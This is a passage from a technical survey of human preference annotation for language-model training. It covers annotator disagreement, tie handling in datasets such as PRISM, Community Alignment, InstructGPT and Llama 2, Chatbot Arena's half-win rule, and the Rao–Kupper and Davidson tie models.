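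DPO ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average score and no group likes it strongly. Shirali and colleagues prove that the average scores cannot be recovered from anonymous votes. DPO can be approximately corrected if each judgment comes with a second one by the same person.

### Changing the format or the annotators

Disagreement also depends on whom researchers ask and how they ask. In *DMoERM*, three annotators ranked some pairs of creative texts directly. For other pairs, they first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, and then gave an overall preference. They agreed on the overall preference more often when they scored first. Scoring may have made them read more carefully, or it may have led them all to weigh the same qualities, which would raise agreement by suppressing differences in taste.

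Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude from comparing their students with language models that disagreement depends on the annotators as well as on the format. They treated the response that was more predictable to a model as its preference, and counted the 20% of pairs with the smallest difference in predictability as ties. Most pairings of models had a weighted kappa above 0.8, far higher than the students' agreement. The pairs on which two models diverged most had an overlap below 0.07 with the pairs that divided the students, whereas the overlap between the students' two formats was 0.25. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most pairings matched a model with its own fine-tuned version, so their high agreement is unsurprising.

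*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares how trained in-house annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs of responses, on subjects such as logic, mathematics and general knowledge. Both groups could call the responses equal. They gave the same answer on 70% of the pairs and preferred opposite responses on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group declared a tie and the other had a preference. Most of the disagreement was therefore over whether a pair was a tie. Neither group judged the pairs a second time, so this disagreement could be the ordinary inconsistency of people judging close pairs.

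## PRISM and Community Alignment: preferences across countries and values

PRISM and Community Alignment are preference datasets designed to record differences between people. Both include participants from several countries and store each judgment with an identifier for the person who made it. Participants score responses on a slider in PRISM and pick one response out of four in Community Alignment.

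### Who took part in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific. The UK and US samples have at least 300 people each and roughly match the census for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. All participants spoke English, and the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

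Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they want a language model to behave. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual, well-written and helpful responses at 87 to 89 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values or culture, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

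Most participants (1,396) then talked to language models. Kirk and colleagues asked them to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community disagree on. The participant wrote the opening prompt, and up to four models from a pool of 21 replied. The researchers told the models to use no more than 50 words, which limited the influence of length, the most common source of disputes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

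The participant rates each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset stores the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant never sees. The model with the highest score continues the conversation, and the participant then rates two of its replies at each turn. The participant's identifier links every score to their survey answers.

### Ties on a slider

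Participants who want to give two replies the same score may miss by a point or two because they don't see the numbers. Analysts therefore have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same participant rated identical replies, usually because two versions of a model produced the same text. The scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. Kirk and colleagues recommend a tie threshold of 5 to 10 points, which is a numerical estimate of the threshold of perception that Rao and Kupper described. With a threshold of 5, about 20% of the comparisons are ties.

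PRISM also reports 40 cases in which different people rated the same reply to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores in each case were 35.4 points apart on average. Three people who asked "Does God exist?" and received the answer "yes" scored it 71, 17 and 17. Three others said hello and scored the same greeting 1, 24 and 100.

The gap between 5.8 and 35.4 is weaker evidence of differences in taste than the gap between D_same and D_different for repeated votes. Participants usually saw the identical replies side by side, so their similar scores don't show that they would score a reply similarly on another day. People also use sliders differently. If one person gives everything about 90 and another gives everything about 40, their scores differ by about 50 points on every reply, yet they may always agree on which of two replies is better. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't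 tell from the data whether someone scores harshly or is badly served by all the models. There are also few cases, and many are greetings.

Comparing the scores that one person gives two replies avoids the problem of harsh raters, because they mark both replies down. However, participants write their own prompts, so a preference pair in PRISM nearly always has only one judge. PRISM can show that a person found two replies about equal, but it can rarely show whether someone else would have preferred one of them.

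### Rankings that change with the voters

Kirk and colleagues rank the 21 models with Pairwise Rank Centrality. The method starts at any model and repeatedly draws a random challenger, moving to it with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the challenger wins. A model's score is the share of time the process spends at that model in the long run. They count a tie as one win and one loss, which is the half-win convention, so the ranking can't distinguish ties from evenly divided votes.

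The models' ranking depends on which participants are counted. Compared with the ranking for everyone, Google's PaLM 2 drops four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model drops seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model gains seven in Africa. Some of this is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, the samples barely separated the top ten models. The UK and US samples include at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, leaving at most 900 for all other regions combined.

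A region's ranking of models can also reflect what people there ask about. Zephyr, a small open model, does well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 does the opposite. Participants in the US asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. Kirk and colleagues balanced the three types of conversation when ranking the models, but did not hold the topics constant.

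PRISM also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone, by finding the model with the highest average rating in a sample of participants and checking how other people had rated it. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that the wider population liked less. In the US, samples of 100 white participants chose models that suited the whole population at least as well as those chosen by 100 representative participants, but these choices left non-white participants worse off.

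The model that US participants chose most often won only 45% of the time when it was one of the options, compared with 25% for a random pick among four. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. The 45% alone is weak evidence for this. People with identical tastes could produce the same figure, because the model that is best on average will not write the best reply to every prompt.

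### When the responses are too alike

People can reveal a difference in taste only if the responses differ in the relevant way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate is secular, annotators from both groups may find two of them equally good or equally irrelevant. The pair then looks like a tie for everyone, although the same annotators would have disagreed if one reply had been religious.

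To find out how often this happens, they compared people's choices with what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses. Three came from a language model instructed to vary the values expressed. The researchers selected these by hand so that two took opposite sides and the third was balanced. The fourth was the model's default response.

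Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One contrasts secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change, with traditional and religious ones. The other contrasts self-expression (individual autonomy) with survival (economic and physical security). A secular-rational or self-expression choice scores 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's score on each dimension is the average over their choices, excluding default responses.

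In every country, the scores centred on "balanced", and a substantial share of people leaned towards each side. The models were far more uniform. When 21 of them answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

The contrast probably overstates how much people's values differ, because each person's score rests on few choices. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two dimensions, each person saw about seven on each, and fewer remain after excluding choices of the default response. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses on five prompts would have a 42% chance of scoring 0.3 or lower, or 0.7 or higher. A middling score is also ambiguous, because someone who always chooses the balanced response and someone who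 alternates between opposite ones would both score 0.5.

### Producing more varied responses

Developers usually draw each candidate response independently. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the values expressed in sets of four responses drawn independently at a high temperature. Averaged across the models, only 15% of the sets included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase the variety of values, since different words can express the same values.

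Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It works as follows:

1. A single model receives the user's prompt with an instruction to write four responses that "represent diverse values". The instruction names no particular values.
2. The model writes all four in one go, so it can take the earlier responses into account when it writes the later ones.
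3. A program splits the text into four separate responses, which become the candidates.

With this method, 60% of the sets included a traditional response and 53% included a survival response. If 40% of people would choose a traditional response whenever they had the option, traditional responses would make up 6% of all recorded choices at the old rate and 24% at the new one.

They then tested whether models could learn such preferences from the data. For the opening prompts in PRISM, they prepared three sets of candidate responses: independent draws from one Llama model, the original PRISM replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated draws from the same Llama model. The GPT-4o judge simulated an annotator who always prefers one of the four kinds of values. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets beat their original versions on the chosen value only about half the time, which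 is close to chance. Models fine-tuned on the third set won about 70–90% of the time. Using more models therefore did not make up for the lack of variety in values.

This is strong evidence that the candidate responses can limit what a model learns, but the annotator was simulated and perfectly single-minded, so the experiment doesn't show how much more often real people would disagree. More varied candidates should raise the number of disputed pairs, as more annotators per pair do. The resulting rate of disagreement applies to responses chosen for their differences, and people would probably disagree less about the responses chatbots usually give.

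### What Community Alignment can show

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which is separate from the YouGov survey. Annotators in the same five countries, hired through a data-labelling platform, chose one of four responses at each turn of a conversation. At the first turn, three of the responses came from negatively correlated sampling and one was a default response. Some opening prompts were fixed, and annotators wrote the rest.

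| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Form of judgment | Slider score for each response | Choice of one response from four |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Because Community Alignment has shared prompts, we can see how people's choices vary when everybody has the same options, which PRISM rarely allows. But people choose one of four responses and can't record a tie. As with any forced choice, indifference and opposing tastes can therefore produce the same spread of votes.

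Other information in the dataset can help distinguish these cases. Annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each, so researchers can check whether someone who chose a religious reply once tends to do so elsewhere. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing. An explanation such as "I couldn't decide" would be informative, although people's explanations are not always reliable evidence of why they chose a response.

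### Group differences and individual differences

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that, on these everyday prompts, preferences along the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions differed greatly within each country but did not vary significantly between countries. Kirk and colleagues likewise describe the differences in scores between demographic groups in PRISM as very minor.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for group differences in 27,375 ratings by 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The responses came from a model without safety filtering. Participants rated one response at a time on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree",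 so the study measures reactions to single responses, not preferences between them.

Their regression, which adjusts for the other characteristics listed in the survey, gives these differences:

| Group | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% lower for toxicity, 20.9% lower for stereotypical bias |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 27.9% higher for sensitivity, 27% higher for emotional awareness |
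| Black participants | White participants | 58% higher for sensitivity, 44% higher for emotional awareness |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | 40.6% lower for helpfulness |

The differences are smaller than these figures make them sound. The type of regression that Ali and colleagues used normally estimates odds, so 58% probably means the odds of a higher rating are 58% greater. If half the white participants called a response sensitive, about 61% of the Black participants would. If the two groups were the same size, group membership would explain just over 1% of the variance in their answers.

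Knowing the individual could explain much more. If people are evenly split over a pair of responses and each person picks their own favourite 80% of the time, they would repeat their choice 68% of the time, as in the ten-person retest described earlier. Knowing each person's favourite would then explain 36% of the variance in votes. This is an upper limit for the same pair, and predicting someone's choice on a new pair from their previous choices is harder.

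Agreement within groups was also low. For toxicity, Ali and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants, with 0.38 for both men and women. Disagreement within a group was therefore 56% to 67% of the level expected by chance. If gender or politics explained most of the differences, people in the same group would agree far more. However, alpha counts both lasting differences between people and inconsistency in one person's ratings as disagreement, and the study can't separate the two because participants did not rate anything twice.

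The more direct comparisons come from annotation tasks that don't involve choosing between model responses. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) cite two 2025 studies, by Orlikowski and colleagues and by Sorensen and colleagues, as evidence that a person's earlier annotations or values predict their judgments better than demographic labels do. Orlikowski and colleagues' data are mostly ratings of ordinary texts, such as tweets, Reddit comments and emails. People's backgrounds may affect whether they find a comment offensive more, or less, than they affect which chatbot responses they prefer.

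A group average can hide disagreement within the group. Occhipinti and colleagues reproduce a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. All the men chose the second or third point. Two of the women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle and one chose "very offensive". Both groups had the same average, although the men nearly agreed and the women were divided.

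Small group differences can still matter to a developer who trains on thousands of ratings, because individual quirks tend to cancel out, leaving the tendencies a group shares. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on ratings from one group at a time and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Training on liberals' ratings produced emotional-awareness scores about 5 percentage points higher than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores about 3.5 points lower than training on men's. An overall average can also hide poor results for small groups. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with DPO on either PRISM or Community Alignment fitted the preferences of some education groups much better than others.

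### Keeping grades and disagreement

Ali and colleagues also varied how they prepared the toxicity ratings for training. They trained with DPO and measured how far toxicity fell compared with the original models:

| Preparation of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five points, all ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Three points (disagree, neutral, agree) | −0.225 |
| Two points, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
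| Five points, average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Five points, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five points, first rater only | −0.146 |
| Five points, only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

The five-point version reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point version. All three scales come from the same five-point ratings, so the comparison tests the effect of discarding information, not how people would answer a simpler question. Going from three points to two removes the neutral ratings, so it is the step closest to dropping ties. It made the result slightly worse, but the difference was marginally significant.

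Keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. The gain might also come from having more training data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 different responses. Requiring full agreement left even less data, because raters gave differing scores to about 85% of the responses, with "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as different scores.

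Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves one label per response, as majority voting does. The amount of data therefore can't fully explain the advantage over majority voting. Averaging can also hide disagreement, as with HelpSteer2's scores, so its success suggests that the advantage came from taking all the grades into account, and that the model did not need to know whether the raters had agreed.

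## Training datasets: what annotators may answer and what happens to ties

Developers decide which answers annotators can give and which of those answers to keep, which determines whether a reward model is trained on any ties. These decisions vary widely, even between successive models from the same company.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used pairwise judgments to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long. OpenAI then applied similar methods to language models. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes training a model that answers questions by searching the web, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement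 Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains how Anthropic collected its helpful and harmless conversations. *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describe Meta's methods. For Qwen2, a family of models from Alibaba, Chen and colleagues quote the developers' description.

| Dataset or pipeline | Answers allowed | What the developers did with ties and near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Left, right, "tie" or "can't tell" | Kept ties with the label 0.5; left out "can't tell" |
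| WebGPT, 2021 | Five points, with "equally good" in the middle | Kept ties with the label 0.5; merged "better" and "much better" |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranking of four to nine responses, ties encouraged | Dropped ties |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, 2022 | One response, with the strength of the preference | Dropped the weakest grade; gave the rest equal weight |
| Llama 2, 2023 | One response, with one of four grades down to "negligibly better / unsure" | Kept all four grades |
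| Llama 3, 2024 | One response, with one of four grades down to "marginally better" | Kept the top two grades; discarded the rest |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | A score from 1 to 5 for each response | Left samples with high disagreement out of the first release |
| MultiPref, 2024 | A tie, or one response slightly or significantly better | Published one combined label for four annotators |
| Qwen2, 2024 | None at this stage; a reward model scores several responses | Paired only the highest-scoring response with the lowest |
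| Community Alignment, 2025 | One response out of four | Had no ties to handle |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | Five points, with "about the same" in the middle | Used only "much better" judgments |

The two newest entries show no trend towards using ties.

### Equal, or impossible to compare

Christiano and colleagues were the only developers in the table who gave annotators separate buttons for "equal" and "can't tell". In the instructions for one task, keeping a pendulum upright, they told annotators to expect many ties, because the pendulum would often have fallen over in both clips, and many "can't tells", because it would often be off the screen. Ties were useful because they meant that both clips were equally bad. The researchers left out the "can't tell" comparisons because they gave no information about the clips' quality.

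Later developers mostly merged the two answers. Llama 2's lowest grade covers both annotators who see a tiny difference and those who don't know which response is better. OpenAI let InstructGPT annotators skip unclear prompts and WebGPT annotators flag nonsensical questions, but these options were for problems with the prompt rather than difficulty comparing the responses.

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations also used ties for responses that were hard to compare. Annotators were to mark two responses as tied if the responses were similarly helpful but wrong or harmful in different ways, and it was unclear which would do more harm. People with different priorities might have strong and opposite preferences between two such responses.

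### Forced choice

Some annotation tasks can't continue unless the annotator chooses a response. Anthropic's annotators talked with a model and, at each turn, picked one of two responses to continue the conversation, even if they liked both equally. The interface also recorded how strongly they preferred the response they picked, so Anthropic could remove the weakest preferences.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out how forcing a choice affects reward margins. They assume that annotators who would have declared a tie pick at random. Suppose that 50 of 100 annotators prefer response A, 10 prefer B and 40 find them equal. Under a forced choice, A gets about 70 votes, which gives a margin of 0.85 (the log of 70/30). Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives the same margin.

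Liu and colleagues prove that forced choices shrink estimated margins towards zero if annotators declare ties according to Rao and Kupper's threshold rule. For example, if two equally good responses would tie half the time, a true margin of 1 is estimated as 0.77. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but it underestimates how much better one of them is.

Few human-labelled datasets include ties, so Liu and colleagues look for signs of them in Anthropic's data. They use an earlier study in which researchers trained ten reward models on that data and averaged the models' margins for each pair of responses. Many averages were close to zero, and Liu and colleagues argue that such pairs can often count as ties. In one pair, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. The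 average margin is 0.0027, and probably no one would care which response they got.

Another of their examples is less convincing. A user asks about the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*. One response lists several interpretations, including the evil and temptations of London, and the other is a paragraph about homelessness and poverty. The average margin is again zero, but some readers may well prefer the list and others the paragraph, so developers can't recover missing ties from a reward model's margins.

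### Half-win labels

Half-win labels give a model the same training signal for a tied pair as for a pair on which annotators split evenly, but the data file still shows which annotators declared a tie.

Christiano and colleagues note that ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. They were discussing simulated annotators, which declared a tie whenever two clips earned the same score in the game. Those ties were always correct, which makes them more reliable than ties declared by people.

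Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Their model therefore never gives either clip more than a 95% chance of being chosen, which limits how much one careless click can influence training. The assumed rate of random answers is the same for every pair, so it doesn't account for people disagreeing more about some pairs than others.

Ties in WebGPT's data probably reflect more careful reading than ties in most datasets. Annotators spent about ten minutes on each comparison. They rated the references, marked how well the references supported each claim, and compared the two answers on several criteria before giving an overall judgment. Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the overall judgment, because training it to also predict some of the other ratings did not significantly improve it. They kept the ties but treated "much better"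 the same as "better".

WebGPT also counts ties as half-wins in its reported results. Human judges gave its best model's answers a 56% win rate against human-written ones. That could mean 56 wins and 44 losses out of 100 comparisons, or 36 wins, 40 ties and 24 losses.

Nakano and colleagues measured agreement similarly in WebGPT, counting half an agreement when one annotator declared a tie and the other stated a preference. In the invented table from the explanation of kappa, two annotators give the same answer on 70 of 100 pairs, and on another 20 only one of them declares a tie. Their agreement is 70% by the usual count and 80% by WebGPT's. The 73% agreement between annotators that WebGPT reports is therefore probably higher than the share of identical answers.

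### Discarding ties and near-ties

The main argument for discarding near-ties is that their labels are unreliable. Meta tested its Llama 2 helpfulness reward model on judgments that it had held out from training:

| Annotator's grade | Reward model picked the same response | Equivalent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 1.43 |
| Better | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.44 |
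| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 0.19 |

The last column gives the Bradley–Terry margin at which annotators would pick the favoured response that often. Random guessing would match half the labels, so the reward model can learn little from the lowest grade. *Llama 2* attributes the low accuracy on similar responses to annotators' subjectivity and their reliance on small details.

Meta nevertheless kept the near-ties for Llama 2. For Llama 3, it discarded pairs with "similar responses" both when training the reward model and when training the language model with DPO. Some Llama 3 data also included an edited version of the chosen response, which ranked above both originals. Editing can therefore supply a useful pair even if the originals were close.

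Discarding near-ties loses more data as models improve. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, using newer models to write the responses in later batches. Over time, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. Discarding near-ties would therefore have removed more of the later batches, which came from the best models.

Scoring responses separately can also leave many pairs close together. *AIR* (2025), an analysis of how to build preference datasets, scores responses from 0 to 9, and the most common differences between paired responses are 0 and 1. Requiring a difference of at least 2 would exclude both of these groups. *AIR* also reports that DPO worked better on prompts whose responses varied less in score. This finding concerns the choice of prompts, not of pairs, but it suggests that responses with very different scores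 aren't always the most useful.

How much information is lost by dropping ties also depends on how people gave their judgments. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at once. If someone ranks A first, B and C equal second, and D last, there are six pairs, and dropping ties removes only the pair of B and C. Both still lose to A and beat D, so the remaining five pairs don't favour either B or C. In a dataset with only two responses per prompt, dropping a tie removes all the information about how those responses compare.

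If a pair has several votes, dropping the ties also changes its margin. With 50 votes for A, 10 for B and 40 ties, dropping the ties leaves A with 50 of 60 votes and raises the margin from 0.85 to 1.61. Whether 1.61 is too high depends on how ties arise. In Davidson's 1970 model, ties don't affect the ratio of wins to losses, so dropping them doesn't distort the margin. Under Rao and Kupper's threshold rule, ties replace a larger proportion of the weaker response's wins than of the stronger one's, so the remaining votes overstate the difference.

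### Filters that remove disagreement

Other filters, such as HelpSteer2's, affect disputed pairs more than ties. Meta excluded from its safety data every example in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the grounds that people would also prefer safer responses. If 60 people prefer a refusal and 40 prefer an answer that Meta considers unsafe, only the 60 votes for the refusal remain, and the pair looks unanimous. Meta may have good reasons not to train on the other 40 votes, but without them the dataset doesn't show how many people preferred the other answer.

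Developers can also try to reduce disagreement by choosing who judges. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive, using 75% agreement as a flexible cutoff. The selected annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This comparison provides no evidence that screening made annotators agree more with each other, although it may have brought their views closer to the researchers'.

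In some datasets, a few people supply most of the judgments. Five contractors provided about half of WebGPT's data, and at one stage about 20 people had produced around 80% of Anthropic's. A reward model trained on such data may learn those people's habits.

### Graded scales

A graded scale distinguishes clear preferences from near-ties, but it doesn't always record ties. Llama 2's scale has no option for a tie, so annotators who see no difference must still choose a response and then mark it "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's loss function adds a larger margin for stronger preferences and no margin for the lowest grade. Pairs with that grade therefore get the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which still trains the model to score the chosen response higher rather than to score the two equally.

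MultiPref and HelpSteer2 both allow ties. Zhang and colleagues explain that developers can train a reward model to predict scores like HelpSteer2's without first turning them into preferences. Responses with equal scores then stay in the training data and need no special label.

Many developers collect grades but, like Anthropic, give every preference they keep the same weight in training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a wider problem, that most DPO methods treat a pair the same way whether the preferred response is only marginally better or the rejected one is harmful. Afsharrad and colleagues list several loss functions that use grades, but developers have to set the value of each grade by hand.

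*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that even minimal interface choices can influence how people express their preferences. Its experiments trained people to judge as a chosen preference model assumes, which produced better reward functions. The share of near-ties in a dataset may therefore depend on the scale's wording as well as on how similar the responses are.

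### Pairing the best with the worst

Developers can also try to avoid near-ties when they choose which responses to compare. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that comparisons between similar responses often have no clear right answer, and that such pairs were common because both responses came from the same model. For Llama 2, Meta drew responses from two versions of the model and varied the temperature. For Llama 3, it used two different models.

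Qwen2's developers sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest for DPO. Chen and colleagues consider this an effective but wasteful way to get clear preferences.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses doesn't guarantee that the preference between them is real. On an easy factual question, all the responses may be equally good, with scores that differ only through random errors in the reward model. Drawing more responses then widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the gap will be 1.1 standard deviations on average for two responses and 2.8 for eight.

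Qwen2's rule probably also leaves out responses that divide people. If half of users would love a response and the other half would hate it, a reward model that predicts average ratings will score it near the middle. The rule would then exclude it, although it might be the most informative response for learning how people differ.

### One batch under each convention

To compare the conventions, suppose one annotator judges each of 100 pairs and has a clear preference on 50, a slight preference on 30 and no preference on 20. Suppose also that ten of the 50 clear pairs are disputed, meaning that half of all people strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other. We can't tell from the annotator's judgments that these pairs are disputed.

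| Convention | Pairs left | Labels | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 100 | 100 wins, 20 of them arbitrary | 10% |
| Half-win label | 100 | 80 wins and 20 labels of 0.5 | 10% |
| Discarding ties | 80 | 80 wins | 12.5% |
| Discarding ties and slight preferences | 50 | 50 wins | 20% |
| Graded scale with a tie option | 100 | 50 clear wins, 30 slight wins and 20 ties | 10% |
| Best against worst | 100 new pairs | 100 wins | Depends on the new responses |

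Under the last convention, the developer has to draw more responses to the same 100 prompts because the original batch has only two per prompt. The chosen pairs may include none of the original pairs.

Under a forced choice, the 20 arbitrary labels can do more harm than random noise. Suppose the longer response wins half of the 80 pairs on which the annotator has a preference. If the annotator also picks the longer response in all 20 ties, it wins 60 of the 100 pairs. The reward model then learns a preference for length that the annotator doesn't have.

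Discarding weak preferences makes this annotator's labels cleaner but doubles the share of disputed pairs, from 10% to 20%. A strong preference shows only that one person cares about the difference, and another person may prefer the other response just as strongly. The developer may end up with a larger share of disputed labels while believing that only clear cases remain.

Having more annotators judge each pair would reveal most of the disputes. We would expect two annotators to disagree on about five of the ten disputed pairs, and four to disagree on about nine. But combining their votes can hide the disputes again. If four annotators judge each pair and the developer records an even split as a tie, about four of the disputed pairs will be counted with the 20 real ties, and the other six will look like wins.

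## Chatbot Arena: how tie votes affect a ranking of models

Most of the developers described above discard ties or never collect them. Chatbot Arena collects ties in large numbers and counts each one as half a win for both models. This moves the two models' ratings closer together, whatever the reason for the tie.

### The votes and the leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick the better of two responses and learn the models' names only after voting. Under its earlier name, LMArena, the platform told visitors that they could also call the responses tied or decide that neither met their standards. Voters therefore have four options, though most analyses count both of these as ties.

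Arena says it calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model partly because the model is easy to extend. One extension, called style control, adjusts for the length and formatting of responses. Tang and colleagues describe the half-win convention as Arena's rule for ties. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), who studied votes between related models in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, describe it the same way.

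The leaderboard can also show models as tied, but this is different from a tie vote. Arena's *Ranking Method* gives each model a unique rank and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank the model could have, given the uncertainty in all the scores. Two models may have overlapping spreads even if no voter called them equal.

### How a tie moves the ratings

One way to keep ratings up to date is to adjust them after every vote:

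new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the probability of winning according to the current ratings, and K sets the size of each rating update.

Suppose model A is 100 points ahead of model B. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so A's expected result is 0.64. With K = 10, A gains 3.6 points for a win, loses 6.4 for a defeat and loses 1.4 for a tie. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. A tie between two models with equal ratings changes nothing.

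Fitting all the votes at once has the same effect. Suppose model A wins 45 of 100 comparisons with model B, loses 25, and ties 30. If each tie counts as half a win, A scores 60 out of 100, which gives it a lead of 70 rating points. Visitors then ask 100 trivial questions that both models answer equally well, and every vote is a tie. A's score is now 110 out of 200, and its lead shrinks to 35 points, although neither model has changed. If Arena ignored ties, the lead would be 102 points both before and after.

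If every pair of models tied equally often, counting a tie as half a win for each model would mostly shrink the gaps between scores and keep the ranking the same. The ranking is more likely to change when some pairs tie more often than others.

Frequent ties also make a ranking slower to stabilize. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested this without human voters, using programs that label comments as toxic or not. For each comment, the program closer to the correct answer won. When they rounded every program's output to yes or no, 88% of the comparisons became ties. The ranking that counted each tie as half a win still correlated at 0.93 with the programs' accuracy, but they found that rankings with so many ties needed many comparisons to become stable.

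If only votes with a winner help to show which model is better, and a share t of all votes are ties, a ranking needs 1/(1 − t) times as many votes as it would without ties. That is about eight times as many when 88% of votes are ties, and about one and a half times as many at 35%, which is closer to the rate on Arena.

### Two models that predict ties

Two classical extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Each adds one parameter, ν, for how common ties are. (The same formulas can replace Bradley–Terry in preference training.)

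Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, describes how a judge perceives the responses. The judge's impression of the difference between A and B is the true margin d plus random noise. The judge picks A if the impression is above a threshold η, picks B if it is below −η, and otherwise sees no difference. If the noise has the same distribution as in the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities are

P(A) = σ(d − η)

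P(B) = σ(−d − η)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

With ν = e^η, the last line equals (ν² − 1) × P(A) × P(B). When the threshold is zero, ν is 1, so the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a requirement instead. If a model's strength is e raised to the power of its score, then the ratio of P(A) to P(B) should equal the ratio of the two strengths, e^d, however many ties there are. Davidson made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The three outcomes then have these weights:

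A wins: e^(d/2)

Tie: 2ν

B wins: e^(−d/2)

Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the probabilities. (Some papers, including the one by Bakshi and colleagues, write ν for what is 2ν here.)

To compare the two models, suppose that equally good models tie half the time. This requires ν = 3 in Rao and Kupper's model and ν = 1 in Davidson's. The predictions for three margins are:

| Margin d | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
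|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| 1 | Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |
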